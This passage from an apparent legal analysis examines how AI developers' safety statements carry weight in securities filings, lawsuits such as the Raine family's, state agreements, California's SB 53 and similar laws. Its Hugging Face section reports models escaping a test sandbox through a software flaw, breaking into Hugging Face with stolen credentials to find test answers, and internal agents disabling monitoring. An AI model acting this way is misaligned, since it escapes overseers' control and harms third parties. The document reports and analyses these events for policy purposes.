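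The filing presents safety policies partly as a cost. Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the most capable models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. According to Mowshowitz, the filing makes clear that Anthropic will not slow the most advanced work alone and wants the whole industry to slow down together. This position matches the voluntary policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. An investor who has seen both documents would struggle to argue later that they expected Anthropic to stop.

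Anthropic also warns that it has made enemies through its positions. After it refused the Pentagon's demands over military use of its models, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that, according to the filing, the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

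New shareholders will have little say in Anthropic's safety decisions. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the board. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Shareholders who disagree with its decisions can't vote its leaders out, but they can sell their shares, or sue if the company misled them.

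The October filing was a draft, marked as incomplete and open to change. Section 11 applies to the version in force when the sale went ahead in November at $83 a share (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). In a video for investors, Amodei also spoke of "an age of miracles" if the company gets this right and of the need to manage the risks carefully. Section 12 can cover such a video, but section 11 does so only if the company makes it part of the registration statement. Both remarks are probably too vague to support a claim.

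### One sentence in three places

Suppose a developer writes, "Our safeguards stop people from using our models to build biological weapons," but its head of safety knows that its own testers recently got past the safeguards in one attempt out of ten. The sentence is a false statement of present fact wherever it appears, but the consequences depend on the setting.

| | Private company's blog | Interview during the offering | Prospectus |
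|---|---|---|---|
| Main law for investors | Rule 10b-5 | Section 12, Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
| Must investors prove that the company knew? | Yes | Only under Rule 10b-5 | No |
| Must they have relied on the sentence? | Yes, personally | Only under Rule 10b-5 | Generally no |
| Other consequences | Few | Possible delay to the offering | Directors and banks also liable |

A safety statement on a private company's blog carries little risk of investor lawsuits. A fund that bought shares soon after the post would have to show that it read the post, believed it despite having access to better information, and lost money when the truth came out. Because the shares have no market price, the loss may be hard to measure. The SEC could still bring a case, as it did against Theranos, but it is more likely to do so after a company collapses than over a misleading blog post alone.

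If the chief executive says the same thing to a magazine after the company has filed its S-1, the interview may count as an illegal offer even if the statement is true. The company might have to file the article with the SEC or attach it to the prospectus, as Google did. Buyers who can connect the remark with the sale could sue under section 12. The company would then have to prove that it could not reasonably have known about the failed tests, which it couldn't do because its head of safety knew about them.

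City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* gives a real example from September 2026, when Anthropic had submitted its confidential draft but had not yet filed publicly. The phrase "strongest safeguards" is safer than the invented sentence because "strongest" is a comparison, and an incomplete set of safeguards can still be the strongest in the industry. A spokesperson also said the world would benefit if developers jointly paced their releases, which is an opinion about policy and not a claim about whether the safeguards work.

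The sentence could be expensive in the prospectus. Suppose investors buy ten million shares at $80, the test results leak, and the price is $60 when they sue. Section 11 gives them up to $20 a share, or $200 million. If the company can prove that weak sales caused $5 of the fall, it owes $150 million. The investors don't need to find out who knew about the tests.

A competent lawyer would not let the sentence into a prospectus and would replace it with something like Anthropic's wording, in which the safeguards are "intended to detect and block" misuse, are incomplete and have sometimes failed. If a developer's blog has the confident sentence and its prospectus has the cautious one, readers should generally believe the prospectus.

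## Developers' statements as evidence in lawsuits and settlements

Lawyers suing AI developers quote the companies' blog posts, interviews and policies at length, even though their clients are rarely trying to enforce a safety policy. Families have sued over deaths, and Elon Musk sued because OpenAI, which he had helped to fund as a charity, was becoming a business. The lawyers sometimes argue that a statement was a binding promise, but more often they use it to prove something else, such as what the company knew about a danger.

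### When a promise binds by itself

A contract requires an exchange, and a developer that publishes a safety framework usually gets nothing from its readers in return. Courts took this view of some early privacy policies. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed claims that Northwest Airlines had broken its website's privacy policy by giving passenger records to NASA. The judge considered the policy a general statement rather than a contract, and noted that the passengers did not claim to have read it. Business customers, unlike the public, can avoid this problem by having the developer write a safety commitment into their contract.

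Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding even if the person it was made to gave nothing in return. The plaintiff has to show that the company made a clear promise and that the plaintiff reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive told her by phone that the company would take care of it. The profiles stayed up for about two months. When she sued, Yahoo invoked Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled that Section 230 barred her negligence claim but not a claim based on the promise.

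The same court extended this reasoning to a public safety statement in *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). Yolo ran an anonymous messaging app for teenagers and told users that it would ban anyone who sent harassing messages and reveal their identity. After a boy who had received such messages died by suicide, his family alleged that Yolo had never done this. The court let their misrepresentation claims proceed because they rested on Yolo's promise, but held that Section 230 barred their claims about the app's design.

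Both promises were about protecting the person who heard them. Few people could say that Anthropic's old promise to pause training was about protecting them, and nobody is likely to prove a loss from relying on it. A parent who let a child use a chatbot because the developer said it would send alerts about self-harm would have a much better claim.

### How a policy becomes evidence

Courts normally exclude hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered as proof that their content is true. But they make an exception for a party's own statements when the other side offers them. Courts can therefore usually admit a developer's blog post or its chief executive's interview as evidence against the developer, as long as it is relevant. To have the statement admitted, the plaintiff doesn't have to show that it was a promise or that anyone relied on it.

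In a negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the company's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. Courts generally allow the company's own safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care involves, though a company can break a very strict rule of its own without being negligent. In a product liability case, the plaintiff must show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, a policy that the company once followed is good evidence that a safer design was feasible.

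Under a separate rule, courts don't let plaintiffs prove negligence by pointing to improvements made after an injury, because that could discourage companies from fixing dangerous products. California's Supreme Court held in 1974 that this protection does not apply to strict product liability, whereas federal courts apply it to both kinds of claim. A plaintiff might therefore be able to use OpenAI's parental controls, announced after a teenager's death, to prove strict liability but not negligence in a California court, and to prove neither in a federal court. An admission that the old safeguards had a weakness is easier to use because it isn't a repair.

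### What the Raine family cites

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about killing himself. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August and amended their complaint in October. They allege that ChatGPT, then running the GPT-4o model, gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. The *First Amended Complaint*, by the family's law firm Edelson PC, brings claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. Much of its argument about OpenAI's decisions relies on documents OpenAI published.

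| OpenAI's statement | What the family says it shows |
|---|---|
| Behaviour guidelines, 2022 | A safer design existed, because ChatGPT had to refuse self-harm content |
| Description of GPT-4o's memory feature | OpenAI designed the product to deepen users' dependence |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | OpenAI told ChatGPT not to "change or quit the conversation" |
| Model Spec, February 2025 | OpenAI no longer treated self-harm as prohibited content |
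| GPT-5 system card, August 2025 | OpenAI had tested GPT-4o with single questions, not long conversations |
| Blog post, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI knew that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations |
| Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT as a therapist | OpenAI knew of the danger and had not solved it |

The family's case about ChatGPT's design centres on their account of the Model Spec. They allege that five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse outright with one to keep talking, and that it weakened the rules again two months before Adam died. They argue that OpenAI knew how to make ChatGPT refuse outright, because it still refused requests for copyrighted text.

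The documents only partly support this. The 2022 guidelines called for refusing content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. The family reads this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but a teenager who says he is desperate isn't asking for content that promotes it. The May 2024 text also instructed the model to encourage users to seek support and to provide crisis resources. The family alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its "disallowed content", whereas Time describes a revision that introduced such a list and left self-harm off it. The family acknowledges that the new text still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm.

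That last sentence doesn't help OpenAI much, though. If ChatGPT was following the Model Spec when it kept Adam talking, the family can challenge the instructions themselves. If it was violating the Model Spec by helping him, the product didn't do what OpenAI had publicly said it should. OpenAI could still reply that it took reasonable care and that no model follows its instructions perfectly. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, so the family would need training records to show how much it affected what GPT-4o did.

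According to the system card, GPT-4o had scored 100% on a test of whether it safely handled single questions asking for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI tested it on longer conversations, it scored 73.5%. The second figure is more relevant because Adam's conversations were long. But OpenAI published that figure four months after he died, and a later test can show that a product was unsafe without showing that the company knew it at the time.

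The blog post helps fill that gap. In it, OpenAI wrote that "we have learned over time" that safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This is useful for the warning claim, since a company must warn of dangers it knew or could have known about. But OpenAI didn't say in the post when it learned this. The best evidence of what OpenAI could have known about Adam is unpublished. According to the family, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and never ended a conversation.

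Other statements in the complaint are less relevant. The family cites OpenAI's promise of computing power for superalignment, but that research was about controlling future AI, not protecting teenagers. Although nobody could enforce the promise in 2024, it might help persuade a jury that OpenAI consciously disregarded safety, which the family must prove to get punitive damages for negligence. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight states also cite an unfulfilled computing pledge in the consumer-protection suits they filed that October.

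### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI responded in November 2025 that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT’s responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen’s suicide* reports that OpenAI cited its terms of use, under which users were not to ask for advice about self-harm or rely on ChatGPT as their only source of facts. International Business Times UK's *Adam Raine* reports that the terms also barred teenagers from using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and that OpenAI argued Section 230 blocked the claims.

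Both sides are relying on documents that OpenAI wrote. The terms prohibited Adam from discussing self-harm with ChatGPT, but the Model Spec instructed ChatGPT how to respond when people did, and to keep the conversation going. That makes it hard to call his use unforeseeable. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, made a similar point when he said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). OpenAI has a better argument about context. It said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint had quoted selectively from the chats, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

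Section 230 may not help OpenAI much, because it protects companies from liability for what other people write, and ChatGPT generated the answers. Courts have not settled the question. If OpenAI won on this point, the *Yolo* decision would give families a strong reason to base their claims on specific safety promises instead.

### Rulings in the chatbot cases

No court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether OpenAI is liable for a user's death. In February 2026, a California court combined twelve cases against the company, including the Raines', for joint handling before trial, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request were about deaths, two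 of them of minors. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that, early in 2026, the court had not yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused his death. In October, lawyers filed four more suits, which they expect to join the group.

The rulings so far in other chatbot cases have been preliminary too:

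- **Character.AI.** In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's claims over her son's death proceed, including those for defective design and failure to warn. The judge also rejected, at that stage, the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The parties settled before the court reached the merits.
- **A murder and suicide.** In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling was about overlap with state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
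- **An alleged stalker.** In the same month a San Francisco judge ordered that a man's ChatGPT account stay blocked and that OpenAI give his chat logs to the woman suing over his conduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account.
- **The Florida State University shooting.** OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 attack. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

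The order in the stalking case had the most practical effect. It took about a week and got the woman's lawyers records that no developer publishes. None of these rulings decided how much legal weight a published safety statement carries. That question may take years to answer because, as the Character.AI settlement shows, a company that fears a bad precedent can pay to avoid one.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

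Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was the most direct attempt to enforce an AI developer's founding statements. OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would work for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Musk gave it roughly $38 million. In February 2024 he sued in a California court for breach of contract and promissory estoppel, based on what he called a "Founding Agreement". OpenAI replied that no such agreement existed, and he withdrew the suit in June.

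He sued again that August, in federal court. His new claims included fraud and breach of a charitable trust, which requires someone who receives property for a charitable purpose to use it for that purpose. Founding statements support this kind of claim better than a contract claim, because the donor needs to show only what the gift was for. OpenAI (2025) denied the claims and countersued.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. She thought it debatable whether Musk's emails with the founders and the public posts amounted to a contract or a trust. At a hearing in January 2026, she said a jury must decide whether Altman had promised Musk that OpenAI would not convert to a for-profit company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026).

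The jury rejected Musk's suit in May. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that $150 billion was at stake. The verdict is discouraging for anyone who hopes to enforce a developer's mission statement, since few people will have as much money or as many private emails with the founders as Musk did. But it doesn't establish that such statements never bind developers. A jury's verdict sets no precedent for other courts, and a plaintiff can lose a case like this because nobody made the promise, because the defendant kept it, or because the plaintiff sued too late.

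### The Delaware and California agreements

By the time of the trial, two state attorneys general had already turned some of OpenAI's public assurances into conditions. State attorneys general supervise charities, so they can protect a charity's mission without showing that anyone promised them anything. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so OpenAI could not safely restructure its business if either state objected. In September 2025, Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California wrote to OpenAI about its safety record and cited deaths linked to chatbots, including Adam Raine's.

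On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed the restructuring. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. Jennings issued a statement of no objection that set out the terms, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company. Most of the main conditions about safety and control had earlier, voluntary versions.

| Condition | Earlier voluntary version |
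|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Blog post of May 2025 saying that the nonprofit would keep control |
| The company has the same mission as the nonprofit and follows the principles of the OpenAI Charter | The Charter, published on OpenAI's website in 2018 |
| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | The Charter's claim that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" |
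| The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds allow it | Blog post of September 2024 giving the committee power to delay releases |
| The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, and can attend the company's board meetings | None as specific |
| The attorney general gets advance notice of significant changes in governance | None |
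| The company keeps taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others (California) | Blog posts on teenagers' safety, August and September 2025 |

These conditions improve on the blog posts. In 2024, OpenAI could have dissolved its safety committee with another post, as it dissolved the superalignment team. Now it would have to tell the attorneys general first, and they could object.

But several conditions would be hard to breach. The committee can halt a release but has no duty to, so OpenAI can comply without ever halting one. The rule on what directors may consider depends on their reasoning, which a minute-taker can describe favourably. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building human-level AI first. An attorney general could perhaps invoke that promise, but a duty to follow the Charter's "principles"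 leaves plenty of room for argument.

Jennings and Bonta are the main people who can enforce the terms. If OpenAI broke them, either could sue under the agreement and under their powers over charities. Neither document is a court order, so OpenAI would not be in contempt for breaching it. Delaware law also lets shareholders with at least 2% of an unlisted public benefit corporation sue over how its directors balance profit against the company's mission, but large investors have little reason to demand less profit. Users, bereaved families and safety researchers have no rights under either agreement.

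By early December 2026, neither attorney general had announced any action to enforce the terms, though the Hugging Face attack in July and the release of GPT-6 Astra in September had given them reason to ask questions. Bonta's suit over the attack relies on other laws, which offer civil penalties, so the choice doesn't mean he considers the agreement worthless.

### Evidence and enforcement

The Delaware and California terms are enforceable, at least on paper, because officials had something OpenAI needed and required the promises in exchange. The Model Spec is only evidence. The Raines can't ask a court to make OpenAI follow its 2022 guidelines, because OpenAI never owed them a duty to do so. They can win damages and an order requiring new safeguards only if they prove that ChatGPT was defective or OpenAI careless, and that this contributed to their son's death. If a developer skips a promised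 test and nobody gets hurt, there is no injury case in which the promise could serve as evidence.

A developer can end a voluntary commitment by rewriting the page that states it, but the old page can still be used as evidence in court, and the change may make it more damaging. The 2022 guidelines would matter much less to the Raines' lawsuit if OpenAI had never replaced them.

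## Laws that penalise breaking or misstating a published safety policy

To enforce a safety promise under consumer or securities law, someone has to link it to a customer's choice or an investor's loss. A newer kind of statute removes that step by requiring a developer to write a safety policy, publish it and follow it. A developer that doesn't follow its policy violates the statute, even if nobody relied on the policy or was harmed. The developer still decides most of what the policy contains.

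Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect residents' personal information to post a privacy policy and comply with it. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places a similar requirement on developers of the most powerful AI models, who must publish a safety policy and comply with it.

### Who SB 53 covers and what they must publish

The law applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, including later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer, and it is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. Smaller ones must still publish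 basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and not mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) pointed out in its September analysis of the bill that developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of causing a catastrophe as training becomes more efficient. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

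A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework on ten topics. These include capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of model weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around oversight. The developer has to describe how it "approaches" each topic, but the law sets no minimum standard, so a company could apparently write that it does very little outside testing.

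The framework also only has to cover catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The law therefore doesn't cover Altman's post about relaxing ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions, even though the post affected far more people than most safety frameworks do.

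Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. Anthropic's voluntary policy is stricter on this point, requiring the company to publish a change on or before the day it takes effect. The law also doesn't require developers to mark what changed, so a developer could justify a complete rewrite in general terms and leave readers to find the deleted promises themselves.

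When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report by the time of release. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A system card can serve as the report, so system cards are now in effect compulsory for these models. Google published the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks late. Doing so now would risk breaking the law, though Google might argue that the model hadn't been deployed. The law doesn't count a release as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Google had called that release "experimental". The argument seems weak for a model that the general public can use.

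Developers may redact trade secrets and material whose release would endanger security or public safety. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could still ask for it.

### False statements, honest mistakes and penalties

The most important clause for informal disclosures is probably the one that bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It applies to statements outside the framework and in any type of document, including a blog post, an interview, or a policy that the company calls voluntary. A second ban, for large developers only, covers false statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

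Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely says that a safeguard works, without having asked anyone who tested it, might meet the first condition but not the second.

The exception covers only statements, and a developer can break its framework without making any. If OpenAI honestly and reasonably believed that its framework did not require misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, that belief would excuse it for saying that it had complied, but not for omitting the safeguards if a court decided that the framework did require them. The court might, however, set a lower penalty.

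The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't define a single violation. If a developer releases a model without a promised safeguard, this might count as one violation or as one for every day the model stays available. The penalty clause provides only for a monetary penalty, not for an order to install the safeguard.

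Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which may be a bigger weakness. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and his own suspicions.

SB 53 does protect some of those employees. Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and the developer may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The list of recipients does not include outside evaluators, so if the dispute over Tomek Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI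 is really about what he told METR, these protections would probably not help him.

### What legislators took out

SB 53 replaced a much tougher bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to undergo outside audits and to be able to shut a model down. If a model caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

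State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, focused the second on transparency, then weakened that bill too. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The table compares the law with drafts from the summer of 2025, mostly the one that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed in July.

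| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control that a developer must report | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or injury |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls | Always reportable outside a test for such deception | Only if it also shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
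| Outside audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Honest and reasonable misstatements | No exception | Exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

The July draft would also have helped outside evaluators. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop companies that assess catastrophic risk from giving information to the attorney general. Developers' transparency reports would have had to state how much access outside testers got before release, whether the testers were independent, and what the developer had forbidden them to disclose. Now developers only have to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". METR had to negotiate for its right to disclose Anthropic's redactions, whereas the July draft would have required developers to publish some of that information.

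Legislators also tightened the bill in places. They added the words "comply with" to the July draft's requirement that developers write, implement and publish a policy. They also added a ban on lying about compliance and lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to 50. The duty to follow a published policy therefore became clearer, even though the penalties and the checking became much weaker.

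### The Hugging Face attack

The first big test of the rules on incidents came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had deliberately switched off the filters that normally stop them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models ran in a sandbox whose only connection to the internet was an internal service that fetched software libraries. They exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test, and got in partly with stolen credentials.

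Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The day before, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also communicated with law enforcement.

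Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. Four kinds of incident qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
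- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The attack probably fits none of them. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the first and third. The second can cover an autonomous cyberattack, but nothing suggests that this one caused anywhere near $1 billion of damage.

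The fourth is less clear. KQED's conclusion that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running seems too broad. The exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its own developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. A better argument for OpenAI is that exploiting a software flaw isn't deception, at least on the facts it disclosed in July.

A later disclosure looks closer to the fourth kind. Boone writes that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI would have had to report this to the state if the agents did it by deception, outside a test, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The public wouldn't necessarily know about such a report, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

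The July 2025 draft included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", so it would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, Wiener still told KQED that the law was strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling the gap a mistake.

The gap affects only incident reports. OpenAI still had to follow whatever its framework required for models it used internally, and the law still prohibited it from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general could have investigated a possible breach of either duty under SB 53, whether or not the attack was reportable.

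On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law in a LinkedIn post. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. A year earlier, it had lobbied against SB 53, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, thought the new requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary.

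Whatever OpenAI's motive, monitoring would fix a flaw in the 15-day reporting deadline. The 15 days begin only when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may never have to report one. KQED reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the July attack days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing.

### One policy for the law and another for everything else

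Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 framework shortly before the law took effect. It could have used its Responsible Scaling Policy for this purpose, but kept that older policy as a voluntary document. OpenAI has had a similar arrangement since May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic explained that the voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, "even when that goes beyond or otherwise differs from current regulatory requirements". If every sentence in a safety policy can lead to a penalty, a careful lawyer will remove the ambitious ones, so it is reasonable for a company to publish its high aims in a separate document that doesn't make each one a legal duty.

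In the same announcement, though, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition increases. Two months later, Anthropic openly abandoned its promise to pause training. SB 53 apparently did not protect that promise, because Anthropic had kept it in the voluntary document.

Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls Anthropic's compliance framework "significantly thinner" and objects that it defines risk levels without binding the company to particular safeguards for each. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to follow. Gallagher fears that other developers will copy Anthropic because of its strong reputation for safety.

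Anthropic's compliance framework is broader than its voluntary policy on at least one subject. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy's list of risks in February 2026, but the framework still covers both, according to the summary Anthropic published in July. This is probably because SB 53 includes them in its definition of catastrophic risk, so a framework that ignored them would be hard to defend. The law has therefore kept the subject in Anthropic's published policies, although it doesn't determine how much protection Anthropic must provide.

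An attorney general might also argue that the law covers a policy even if the developer calls it voluntary. The law defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fairly describes the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic would reply that the law requires one framework and that it has clearly identified its own. Anthropic's reading is probably the better one, but no court has considered the question.

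Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House on AI, defends the law's lack of detailed requirements. In Gallagher's summary, he argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should take the lead. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly argues that the law leaves room for experiments while giving the state the information it needs to deal with new risks.

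Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think companies should write the standards they have to meet. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a similar system for AI, in which licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods that achieve goals set by the government.

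Ball's argument is strongest against fixed technical rules, such as a compulsory benchmark score, which could be obsolete within a year. It is less convincing against requiring each company to state in its framework what it will do when a model crosses one of the framework's thresholds, because legislators could require a definite answer without choosing it themselves.

### New York and the European Union

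New York and Illinois have since passed laws similar to SB 53, covering safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that matched existing industry practice became law.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) had a similar history to SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing amendments that cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. The New York law is still stricter because developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours and a new office in the state's Department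 of Financial Services will oversee them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

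Signatories write their own safety frameworks, as developers do in California, but the code places more requirements on the content. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) quotes a measure requiring signatories to apply safeguards throughout a model's life to ensure that its systemic risks "are acceptable". Each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the European Commission's AI Office, which sees the framework without redactions.

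The code also requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition doesn't include manipulation. Anthropic didn't list manipulation when it announced its compliance framework in December 2025, but the July 2026 summary does, as does OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The companies probably wrote these documents partly for Europe. If so, the European code may be improving the disclosures available to Californians.

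Breaking the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is not in itself an offence, but the European Commission can fine a developer for breaching the AI Act or for answering the Commission's requests with misleading information. It has had this power since 2 August 2026. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

### Eight minutes of sales

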